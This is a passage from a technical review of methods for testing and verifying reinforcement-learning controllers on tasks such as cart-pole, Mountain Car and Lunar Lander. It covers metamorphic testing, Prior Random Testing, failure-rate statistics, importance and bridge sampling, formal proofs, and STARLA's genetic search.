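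Eniser and colleagues identify avoidable failures without a second policy. They use a form of metamorphic testing, which compares a program's results on related inputs when nobody knows the correct result for either. They run the policy from two starting states, one of which is known to be easier. If the policy succeeds from the harder state but fails from the easier one, the failure was avoidable, because the easier state must also be solvable.

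The argument also works when chance plays a part. Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from start $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve from there. Suppose $t$ is easier than $s$, but the policy fails more often from $t$. Then

$$P^*(t) \le P^*(s) \le P_\pi(s) < P_\pi(t).$$

The first inequality holds by the definition of "easier", the second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the last is the observed result. Together they show that some policy does better from $t$ than the policy being tested.

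Eniser and colleagues tested three games, making starts easier in each. They removed a car ahead of the agent in a highway game, lowered the ground in Lunar Lander to give the lander more time, and smoothed the terrain in BipedalWalker. They changed each start only a little, because a policy that does poorly from one start will usually fail from a much harder version, and testers then learn nothing by comparing the two. They tried up to 500 variations of each start.

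The highway game was small enough for the researchers to work out exactly which failures were avoidable. The method found 553 out of an average of 589 faulty starts. A faster version, which fixes the random events and runs each start only once, found about 59 faulty starts per session in Lunar Lander. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random events, 98 percent of those starts were still faulty.

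A person still has to decide which starting state is easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* automates this decision, but for classical planning, where a formal model lists every possible action and its effect. Most simulators used in reinforcement learning don't provide such a list.

Gross and colleagues applied the method to cart-pole using Gimitest, their open-source testing tool. Gimitest wraps a simulator's functions for starting an episode and taking a step, so a tester can set the starting state, alter what the policy observes or check the state at any point. They made starts easier by reducing the pole's angle, and found over 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from a larger angle but failed from a smaller one. These were typically starts with higher or negative angles and positions. They do not report how many pairs they tried, so the count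 doesn't show how often this happens.

A pole that starts closer to vertical can be harder to balance if it is already rotating. Suppose the pole is rotating to the left at 2.6 radians per second. If it starts 8 degrees to the right of vertical, pushing the cart steadily to the left stops the pole about 6 degrees to the left of vertical. If it starts upright, the same pushes cannot stop it before it passes 12 degrees to the left. Comparing starting positions by lean alone is reasonable when the pole starts nearly still, as in Gymnasium's default range, but it can produce false alarms when the pole is already rotating quickly.

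Cart-pole offers a safer comparison. Reversing the signs of all four starting values gives a mirror-image start that is exactly as difficult as the original. If a policy succeeds from one and fails from the other, the failure was avoidable, and the tester doesn't need to judge how difficult either start is. By this test, the failures on the left side of Lin and colleagues' range were avoidable wherever the policy succeeded from the matching start on the right.

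### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues use difficulty as a guide to where failures are likely. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), relies on the tester to say which starting values make the task hardest. These are the edges of the allowed range in cart-pole, Lunar Lander and the Humanoid, and the middle in Mountain Car. Eniser and colleagues found that a policy can pass a difficult case and fail an easier one, which Lin and colleagues cite as a reason not to test only the hardest starts. PRT therefore tests those first and then spreads out over the rest of the range.

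PRT picks its first test case at random. It builds each later one as follows:

1. For each starting value, such as the cart's position, look at the earlier test cases and find the emptiest part of the range. A gap between two earlier values scores half its width, and a gap at the edge scores its full width.
2. Take the value with the largest gap relative to its range. Place the new case near the middle of that gap, or near the edge of the range if the gap is there.
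3. Keep only the earlier cases closest to the new one in that value, and repeat with the remaining values until the test case is complete.

Suppose earlier cases have the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 in a range from 0 to 1. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.2, but the gap between 0.7 and the edge scores 0.3, so the next value is close to 1. PRT tests the edges first because of this scoring. If its first cart-pole case puts the cart slightly right of centre and moving left, the second puts it near the left end of the range and moving right at close to full speed, with the pole's angle and angular velocity also at their far edges.

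Step 3 makes PRT look for gaps in combinations of values as well as in each value alone. With $n$ earlier cases and $M$ starting values, PRT keeps a fraction $(n+1)^{-1/M}$ of the cases each time. For cart-pole with 80 earlier cases, this fraction is one third, so 80 cases shrink to about 27, then 9, then 3. Searching for the emptiest point across all the values at once would be far slower.

A confidence setting $\lambda$ controls how closely PRT follows the calculated position. PRT draws a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and moves the new value away from the middle of the gap by $|1-2\theta|^\lambda$ times half the gap's width. At $\lambda = 1$, the value is equally likely to land anywhere in the gap. Lin and colleagues used 20, which puts the value within 2 percent of the half-width from the middle about 82 percent of the time. For Mountain Car, they flipped each half of the range so that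 the edges became the middle, where PRT started.

PRT uses the positions of earlier test cases but not their results, so a tester can generate all the test cases in advance and run them in parallel, as in random testing.

Lin and colleagues tested one policy per task, each with a failure rate below 0.5 percent, and repeated every search 20 times. These are the average numbers of runs to the first failure, with the savings calculated from them:

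| Task | Failures in 100,000 random runs | Random testing | PRT | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 87% |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 87% |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 80% |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives the saving as over 50 percent, while its results section gives it as at least 40 percent in one place and at least 50 percent in another. The averages support the higher figure, but 20 searches are few for a quantity that varies this much, and random testing on the Humanoid seems to have taken longer than expected by chance. With 112 failures in 100,000 runs, it should need about 893 runs on average to find one, rather than the measured 1,261. Compared with 893 runs, PRT's saving is 41 percent. The same correction changes the other three savings by only a few percentage points.

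PRT also had the lowest average time on every task. Its cart-pole searches took 1.9 seconds, compared with 15 for random testing, or about 31 milliseconds per random run. On Mountain Car it needed more runs than MDPFuzz but finished in 2.2 seconds, while MDPFuzz took 4.7. On the Humanoid, its lead over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant, but its worst search took 1,461 runs, compared with 3,069 for the worst random search.

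These results depend on the ranges as well as the method. Lin and colleagues use a wide range of starting positions in cart-pole, which makes the edges much harder than the centre. With Gymnasium's default range, the edges are only slightly harder, so testing them first should help much less. PRT also treats all corners of the range as equally difficult, although a cart near the end of the track is more likely to fail if it is moving outwards than inwards.

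### The shapes of failure regions

To see why PRT works, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of nine policies, three each for cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. The policies came from eight training algorithms, and the researchers ran up to 100,000 PRT test cases on each policy. They left out the Humanoid, which has too many starting values to map.

Failures occurred in two kinds of region. Block-shaped failures form solid clusters, mostly where the task is hardest, and they appeared in the same task under different training algorithms. This is the best evidence for using difficulty to guide testing, since a tester can predict roughly where to look before running a new policy. Once a tester finds one of these failures, small changes to it usually produce more. Zolfagharian and colleagues' genetic search also builds on earlier episodes, and it found more failures than random testing.

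Point-shaped failures are surrounded by passing starts and occur away from the difficult areas, so neither difficulty nor a nearby failure helps to find them. PRT can find them only because it eventually covers the whole range, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does so inefficiently.

A search that concentrates on one cluster can miss others. On cart-pole, QD found many failures but none of those in which the cart starts almost still at the far left of the range. Lin and colleagues say more QD test cases would be unlikely to find them. A developer who retrained the policy only on QD's failures would have had no examples from that region.

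## How many runs are needed: statistics and proof

A policy that fails a third of the time will usually fail within the first few runs, but one that fails once in 3,000 runs can easily complete a thousand without a failure. Simple formulas give the number of runs needed if testing is random, meaning that every test case is drawn independently from the same distribution.

### The chance of finding a failure

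If a run fails with probability $p$, it passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95 percent chance, $(1-p)^n$ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

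In Zolfagharian and colleagues' random tests, the cart left the track in 33 percent of episodes. At that rate, $n$ must be at least 2.996/0.400 = 7.5, so 8 runs are enough to find at least one failure with 95 percent probability. A failure rate of 1.1 percent requires 271 runs. That rate is only illustrative, but it lies midway between the rates for a simulated braking car (0.845 percent) and a simulated quadrotor (about 1.37 percent) in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026). The lowest rate, 0.036 percent, is for a simulation of the four-legged Go2 robot walking over bumps and dips. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that the robot's original policy failed in 3.58 of 10,000 episodes. Finding one such failure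 with the same probability takes about 8,300 runs.

If each run fails with probability $p$, the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average, about a third of the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A tester who does $1/p$ runs has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. Lin and colleagues' cart-pole policy failed in 226 of 100,000 random runs, so the first failure should take about 442 runs on average, but a 95 percent chance of seeing one requires 1,325.

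### What clean runs show

The same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every run passes. The largest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of $n$ clean runs satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the rule gives 6 percent and the exact bound is 5.8 percent. A policy that fails once in 20 episodes on average would still pass all 50 about 8 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs.

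The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above 5.8 percent, 50 clean runs would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 5.8 percent, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

If $k$ of the $n$ runs fail, the bound is the largest $p$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge 0.05.$$

One failure in 50 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8 to 9.1 percent, although the observed rate is only 2 percent. The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance and keep the policy unchanged during testing. If a developer repairs the policy after run 30, the next 20 clean runs cannot be combined with the first 30 to calculate a bound, because they test a different policy.

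### Measuring the rate

The natural estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

a formula given by Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*. Solving for $n$ with $\delta$ = 0.1 gives $n = 100(1-p)/p$, which for a rare failure means running until about 100 failures have occurred. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

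| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Cart-pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues | 8 | 200 |
| 1.1% | Illustrative | 271 | 9,000 |
| 0.23% | Cart-pole, Lin and colleagues | 1,325 | 44,000 |
| 0.036% | Simulated Go2, He and colleagues | 8,300 | 278,000 |

A 10 percent relative error is one standard deviation, so a 95 percent interval extends about 20 percent either side of the estimate. Lin and colleagues' 100,000 runs gave a slightly lower relative error of 6.6 percent, with an interval from about 0.20 to 0.26 percent. Doing 278,000 runs would take under two and a half hours at their cart-pole speed of 31 milliseconds per run, but 44 years at the satellite model's 84 minutes per run.

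### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers by running the dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur and then giving each failure less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of test case $x$ under the distribution of interest, and $q(x)$ its probability under the distribution the tester actually uses. With $f_i = 1$ if run $i$ fails and 0 if it passes, the estimate from $N$ runs is

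$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 1 percent of cart-pole starts lie near an edge of the allowed range, where the policy fails 20 percent of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.2 percent, and 1,000 random runs would contain about two failures. If the tester instead takes half of the cases from near the edge, those cases are 50 times too common, and each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 500 runs near the edge produce about 100 failures, so the estimate is

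$$\frac{100 \times 0.02}{1000} = 0.002,$$

which is correct. Its relative error is about 9.5 percent. Random testing would need around 55,000 runs to do as well.

If the policy also fails from one in 1,000 of the other starts, the true rate rises to 0.3 percent, but the 500 runs away from the edge have a 61 percent chance of containing no failure. The estimate then stays near 0.2 percent and looks precise. A single failure among those runs would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. A tester who sampled only near the edge would get about 0.2 percent no matter how many runs they did. The method is correct on average only if $q$ gives some probability to every case that can fail.

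This happened in Kruse and colleagues' tests of a simulated F-16. A safety system pulls the jet out of a dive while its roll and pitch sensors drift, and the jet can fail by hitting the ground or stalling. Random testing put the failure rate at 0.061 percent. The researchers also learned a sampling distribution from earlier runs, using a mixture of bell-shaped distributions in 202 dimensions. The only failures it produced were stalls, and it underestimated the failure rate by about 99.9 percent. The estimates barely varied over 50 repetitions, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

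Their own method, a mixture that varies mainly along a few directions, found both kinds of failure. On a vibrating-oscillator problem, it estimated the failure rate to within a few percent using 30,000 runs. But on the F-16, its better version still underestimated the rate by 49 percent on average, after about 69,000 runs. The same number of plain random runs would have given a relative error of about 15 percent.

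A common protection is to draw some of the cases from the original distribution. Dietrich and colleagues draw a fraction $\alpha$ from a region where a surrogate predicts failures and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. They apply this to a set of starting conditions from which a controller is supposed to meet its requirement, and they want an upper bound on how often it fails there. The binomial bound above no longer works, because a weighted failure does not count as exactly one. They derive a replacement that holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

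$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes. If the surrogate is good, $\hat V$ is small and the gap between the bound and the true rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for random testing. In the braking-car simulation, the two bounds converged at about these speeds. For the quadrotor, with a million runs and 99.9999 percent confidence, the new bound was 1.38 percent and the binomial bound was 1.43 percent, while the true rate was about 1.37 percent. The new method also needs some runs beforehand to learn where failures occur.

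The last term makes the bound weak when there are few runs. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 50 clean runs, the bound is 35 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 5.8 percent for random testing. This bound is therefore a poor choice when only 50 runs are possible.

### Why guided failures don't give a rate

Without the weights, the failures from such a sample greatly overstate the failure rate. He and colleagues trained a model to predict which terrain was likely to make the Go2 fall, and their simulator chose risky terrain more often during evaluation. Each run's weight is the product of the ratios $p/q$ for its terrain choices. They ran the original policy and an improved one on 119,920 matched episodes. In 681 of them, the original policy failed and the improved one passed. The original policy's unweighted failure rate was therefore at least 0.57 percent, about 16 times its weighted rate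 of 0.036 percent.

They could correct for this because they had recorded the probability of every choice. (Uesato and colleagues also base a sampling distribution on learned failure predictions.) Fuzzers and genetic searches usually leave no such record, so dividing their failures by runs mostly measures how well the search worked. Prior Random Testing needed 63 runs on average to find a failure in Lin and colleagues' cart-pole policy. Dividing one failure by 63 runs gives a rate of 1.6 percent, seven times the actual rate.

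Guided runs that find no failures are just as hard to interpret. If the controller passes all 50 cases chosen by a search, the 5.8 percent bound on the failure rate does not apply, because the cases were not independent draws from the distribution of interest. The search may have spent all 50 runs in a safe region. A tester who wants both to find failures and to estimate their rate needs separate random runs for the estimate, and how to split the budget depends on the tester's priorities.

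Even correct weights leave less information than the number of runs suggests. He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm in 50 weighted trials, where it had to put a banana on a plate. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

which equals the number of trials if all weights $W_i$ are equal. Here it was 12.4. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 17. They obtained the interval by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that none of those trials contained.

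### Neural bridge sampling

When failures are very rare, it is difficult to guess a good sampling distribution in one step. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move towards the failures gradually. They need a safety score $f(x)$ that is low when a run goes badly, and they count a failure when it is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. Starting from the original density $\rho_0$, they define a sequence of distributions

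$$\rho_k(x) = \rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\; f(x)-\gamma)}.$$

With $\beta_0 = 0$ this is the original distribution. As $\beta_k$ grows, cases that pass comfortably become rarer and the failures keep their full weight. If $Z_k$ is the total weight under $\rho_k$, then

$$p = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\times\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\times\dots\times\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}}\times(\text{share of failures under the last distribution}).$$

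For instance, four ratios of 0.08 and a final share of 0.4 give $p = 1.6\times10^{-5}$. None of these factors is rare, so each can be estimated from a moderate number of runs. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of cases from the original distribution and run them.
2. Choose the next $\beta$ so that the new distribution still overlaps well with the old one.
3. Copy the cases that came closest to failing and drop some of the others.
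4. Move the copies to nearby cases, using the gradient of $f$ to find lower scores.
5. Train a neural network to map the cases onto a standard bell curve. Two neighbouring distributions overlap more after this mapping, which makes the estimated ratio between them more accurate.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a set share of the batch fails.

Bridge sampling's advantage over random testing grows roughly as $1/(p\log^2 p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. On a synthetic problem, bridge sampling and the two other adaptive methods tested beat random testing only when the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. Lin and colleagues' cart-pole policy fails about twice that often, so random testing might work just as well for it.

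The Mountain Car experiment used a neural network controller that other researchers had formally proved scores more than 90 points from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 when the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, normally distributed with a variance of 0.0001. In 50 million random runs, the controller scored 90 or less in 1.6 of every 100,000. The failing starts form a thin, curved region that is hard to sample.

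Each method had at most 100,000 simulator runs. Over ten trials, the typical relative error was 31 percent for neural bridge sampling and 49 percent for random testing. Without step 5, bridge sampling did worse than random testing, at 62 percent. The result for random testing was probably lucky, since the formula for $\delta$ gives an error of at least 79 percent for that many runs. Neural bridge sampling's advantage may therefore be larger than in these trials, but its 31 percent error is still considerable.

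Sinha and colleagues also compared two car-racing policies with average rewards of 903 and 899. The first scored below 150 in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs and the second in about 1, a difference that cannot be seen in the averages. One race took up to a minute and the simulator could not supply gradients, so they used a surrogate to approximate the gradients.

### What a proof covers

The verified Mountain Car controller's failures do not contradict its proof, which covered only cars that start at rest. Within its limits, though, a proof covers every start in a continuous set, which no number of runs can do. That includes starts in failure regions too small for random testing to hit.

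*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) made proofs easier by replacing the neural network with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Its method, VIPER, runs the current tree and records what the network would do in each state the tree reaches. It then fits a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. For cart-pole, a tree with a single question earned a perfect score.

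They then wrote the tree, the equations of motion and the starting range as a set of conditions, and added the condition that the pole leans too far at some step. Z3, a program that checks whether such conditions have a solution, proved in 1.5 seconds that these have none. The starting range was −0.05 to 0.05 for all four values, which is Gymnasium's default.

This proof covers only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second in the standard task. The cart-pole episode with steady pushes to the right began inside the same range and passed 12 degrees on its eleventh step, so a ten-step check would have missed the failure. Bastani and colleagues also replaced the equations of motion with linear ones, which are close to the originals while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not account for the difference.

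A second cart-pole proof has no time limit. It uses a function that is zero at the upright, centred state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists on a region, the system settles to the upright state from every start in that region. Finding one took 3.9 seconds, with a fifth-degree polynomial in place of the true equations. The guaranteed region includes all starts with each state value within 0.03 of zero. These starts make up 13 percent of Gymnasium's default starting range by volume. The first tree and the original network could not pass this test despite their perfect scores, so the researchers had to train another tree from a classical controller.

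A proof attempt can also find failures that testing missed. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues' network and the tree they extracted from it each scored perfectly over 50 runs. Z3 then found a start near the edge of the screen from which the tree misses the ball. After they added one question to the tree, the proof succeeded. The proof doesn't cover the original network, which handled that start correctly but might fail from others.

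### Repairing a controller that fails verification

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) tracks boxes of states through time. Its controllers divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. At every step, the verifier computes a box that contains every state the system could reach and splits it where it crosses into another cell. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every starting state over the steps computed. If the boxes at one step also all lie inside those of the step before, the controller is safe at all later steps too.

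When a box touches an unsafe state, the program ReachECO looks for a different action in the cell responsible. If no action there helps, it goes back a step and tries again, since the mistake may have come earlier. In one task, Car2D, a car's controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing its action in 39 cells.

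It is unclear whether those cells contained any real failures. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. But the boxes also include states the car can never reach, so a controller can fail verification because a box touches an obstacle that no actual run would hit.

In a docking task that took over 850 steps to verify, one of three controllers was safe in only 75.9 percent of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired and certified it in 1.1 hours. Another controller passed verification unchanged in 23 minutes.

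### Where size and model error stop a proof

Each box is slightly larger than the set of states it encloses, and the excess carries over to the next step. If the excess added 5 percent to the width at every step, the boxes would be more than 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Smaller boxes reduce the excess, but the number needed rises quickly as the state includes more values. Halving the range of each of the Humanoid's 47 starting values produces about 140 trillion boxes. Kresse and colleagues tested only low-dimensional systems and call larger ones the most important remaining challenge. Repair also takes more computation on long tasks, because the search may have to go back many steps. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable.

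A proof also requires equations for the system's dynamics, whereas random testing needs only a working simulator. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their controller for the real Atari version of Pong never loses, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. A Simulink model that contains arbitrary C code presents a similar problem.

A correct proof can certify an unsafe controller if the equations describing the system are wrong. Dietrich and colleagues simulated this kind of error. They calculated the starting conditions from which a following car can avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². It hit the car in front from 0.845 percent of the supposedly safe starting conditions. About 350 runs of the second model, each started at random from the supposedly safe set, would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one collision.

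## Genetic search for failing episodes

When no proof is possible, a tester can use guided testing to try to find more failures than random runs would in the same amount of testing. Zolfagharian and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm called STARLA (Search-based Testing Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents) and compared it with random testing on cart-pole and Mountain Car.

### How STARLA works

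A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over several generations. In STARLA, each candidate is a whole recorded episode, meaning the list of states the policy met and the actions it took. The search goes like this:

1. Run the policy from random starting states and keep the recordings (1,500 of them in cart-pole).
2. Score every episode on three objectives that should indicate how close it is to failing.
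3. Splice promising episodes together at matching states (crossover), without running the simulator.
4. Occasionally alter one state in an episode slightly and run the policy from there (mutation).
5. Store every episode that meets the threshold on at least one objective, keep the best for the next generation, and return to step 2, for at most ten generations.
6. Run the stored episodes in the simulator. Discard those that the policy will not follow or that do not fail.

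Splicing uses no simulator time, so the search can try many combinations and run only the promising ones. But it needs a rule for which episodes fit together and a way to score episodes without running them. STARLA gets both from the policy's action values.

### Grouping states by action values

The policies were deep Q-networks, neural networks that output one number per action. This number, the action value $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total reward over the rest of the episode if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy takes the action with the highest value. Cart-pole gives one point of reward per step, so the value is roughly the number of steps left in the episode.

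STARLA divides each action value by a number $d$ and rounds up. Two states belong to the same group if the results, $\lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$, are equal for every action, so a larger $d$ makes coarser groups. With $d = 1$, a state with action values of 41.3 for left and 42.6 for right belongs to the group (42, 43). Grouping states this way reduced about 250,000 different cart-pole states to 1,035 groups.

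A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether an episode fails. Its only input is which groups the episode visited, ignoring their order. For cart-pole, the researchers used 2,111 episodes: the 1,500 random ones and 611 from the policy's training. Of these, 733 were failures. For Mountain Car, they used 2,260 episodes with 456 failures. They trained the forest on 70 percent of the episodes and measured its accuracy on the rest:

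| $d$ | Cart-pole groups | Cart-pole accuracy | Mountain Car groups | Mountain Car accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% | 10,108 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 10,000 | not tested | not tested | 9 | 93% |

They chose $d = 1$ for cart-pole and $d = 500$ for Mountain Car, which gives 93 groups and 99 percent accuracy. Always predicting a pass would be right for about 65 percent of the cart-pole episodes and 80 percent of the Mountain Car ones. So the forest learned nothing useful from the finest groups, probably because few of them recur from one episode to the next. The best figures are also less impressive than they look, because the forest receives the complete episode, including the last states before the cart leaves the track.

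### The three objectives

The forest's predicted probability of failure is one objective. Another is low total reward. The third is low certainty, where an episode's certainty is the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the runner-up:

$$\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{i=1}^{|e|}\Bigl(P(a_i\mid s_i)-\max_{a\neq a_i}P(a\mid s_i)\Bigr).$$

An episode with a small gap is a good candidate for mutation because a slight change of state can make the policy choose another action. A cart-pole episode is stored if its reward is below 70, its predicted failure probability is 95 percent or its certainty is below 0.04. The selection method, MOSA, keeps the best episode for each objective and does not look for compromises between objectives.

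In cart-pole, the reward objective may lead the search away from the failures it is meant to find. This study counts a failure only when the cart leaves the track, which takes about 76 steps from rest in the centre, even with the pole at a steady 12-degree lean. An episode that scores under 70 has more likely ended because the pole fell.

### One crossover by hand

In the cart-pole episode with steady pushes to the right (episode A), the pole fell to the left after 11 steps. This does not count as a failure in this study because the cart stayed on the track.

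STARLA cuts an episode at a random point. Suppose it cuts episode A after seven pushes, with four steps left, and the network assigns a value of 3.7 to a left push there and 3.9 to a right push. With $d = 1$, the state belongs to the group (4, 4).

STARLA now looks for another episode that visits this group. Suppose that in episode B the cart is at 2.31 m, moving right at 1 m/s, while the pole leans 8.6 degrees to the right and is rotating further right at 0.5 rad/s. Four more pushes to the right take the cart off the track. This state also has four steps left, so the network could plausibly value its actions at 3.6 and 3.8, which puts it in the same group. One child then consists of A up to the cut and B from the matching state onwards:

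| Step | State from | Position in the child (m) | Lean in the child (degrees) | Position in a real run from A's start (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.039 | −0.3 | 0.039 |
| 6 | A | 0.058 | −1.9 | 0.058 |
| 7 | B | 2.310 | 8.6 | 0.082 |
| 8 | B | 2.330 | 9.2 | 0.109 |
| 9 | B | 2.354 | 9.5 | 0.140 |
| 10 | B | 2.382 | 9.5 | 0.175 |
| 11 | B | 2.413 | 9.2 | 0.214 |

The child ends with the cart off the track, so the forest may well rate it a likely failure. But between steps 6 and 7 the cart jumps more than 2 metres in a fiftieth of a second. When STARLA later runs the child from its first state, the policy makes the same 11 pushes and the simulator repeats episode A. The pole falls but the cart stays on the track, so STARLA correctly discards the child.

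Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that states in the same group may differ physically. But they found little variation in position, speed and angle within the groups they checked, so jumps this large may be uncommon.

The second child gets B's beginning and A's ending. (For the first child, the pseudo-code in the original paper mistakenly joins A's beginning to B's beginning. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, his doctoral thesis, corrects that. Even there, the pseudo-code cuts both episodes at the same step number, while the equations cut each one at its own matching state, as above.)

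### Failures found

The researchers ran the search 20 times on each task. A cart-pole search ended with an average of 5,313 stored episodes still to run, and had already run 128 mutated ones, for a total of 5,441. This count excludes the 1,500 initial random runs. That suits a tester who receives a policy from another company along with its test records, or one who has already done the initial runs in simulation and is now testing on hardware. A tester who starts from nothing must also do the initial runs, which brings the total to 6,941.

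For comparison, they drew 100 samples of the same size from a pool of random episodes. These are the average numbers of failures:

| Task | Initial runs | Episodes in the budget | STARLA | Random testing | STARLA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
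| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four differences are statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01. The results for the two budgets are not independent evidence, though, because counting the initial runs adds the same number of random episodes, 1,500, to both methods. STARLA's lead therefore stays close to 570 failures in cart-pole and 70 in Mountain Car, while its percentage lead shrinks. The 20 repetitions show that the result was not just luck in the search, but each task was tested with only one policy, and another policy might give a different result.

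STARLA's hit rate is low for a method whose classifier is 97 to 99 percent accurate. Only 44 percent of the cart-pole episodes it ran were failures, compared with 33 percent for random testing. In Mountain Car, the figures were 16 and 13 percent. One reason is that STARLA also stores episodes with low reward or low certainty, even if the classifier doesn't predict a failure. Another may be that spliced episodes differ from the real recordings used to train the classifier. The researchers do not report how many of the final runs they discarded as invalid, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

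### Rules extracted from the failures

The researchers then trained single decision trees to describe the failures. Each path through a tree is a rule that lists which groups of states an episode must visit or avoid. The rule about carts near the right border came from one of these trees. Since a group is defined only by action values, they interpreted each rule by taking the median position, speed and angle of the real states in its groups.

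The cart-pole rules had a median precision of 98.75 percent (the share of predicted failures that were real) and a recall of 98.9 percent (the share of failures they caught). For Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25 and 93 percent. However, all the failing episodes in this data came from STARLA and all the passing ones from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by recognising spliced episodes. The rule about the right border makes physical sense, which suggests the trees learned more than that, but testing the rules on new passing and failing episodes from random runs would be much more convincing.

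### Replacing what the policy observes

To run a stored episode, STARLA sets the simulator to the episode's first state and lets the policy act. If the policy picks a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives the policy the recorded state instead of the simulator's state. If the policy then takes the recorded action, the run continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode.

Suppose B's ending had begun with a push to the left. The policy pushes right when the cart is at 0.08 m, so STARLA gives it a false position of 2.31 m, and it pushes left. The simulated cart is still at 0.08 m. If the cart later leaves the track, this counts as a failure of the policy, even though the policy would have pushed right if given the correct position.

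Deviations can also occur between very similar states. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that states in the same group lead to the same action, but their definition does not guarantee this. A state with values of 3.7 for left and 3.9 for right leads to a push to the right, and a state with those values swapped leads to a push to the left, yet both are in the group (4, 4).

They defend the replacement by assuming that the environment is stochastic, and by pointing out that the substituted states are real ones that resemble those they replace. They add that real sensors are imperfect, so a policy will sometimes act on slightly wrong readings anyway. Their measure of resemblance is the cosine distance,

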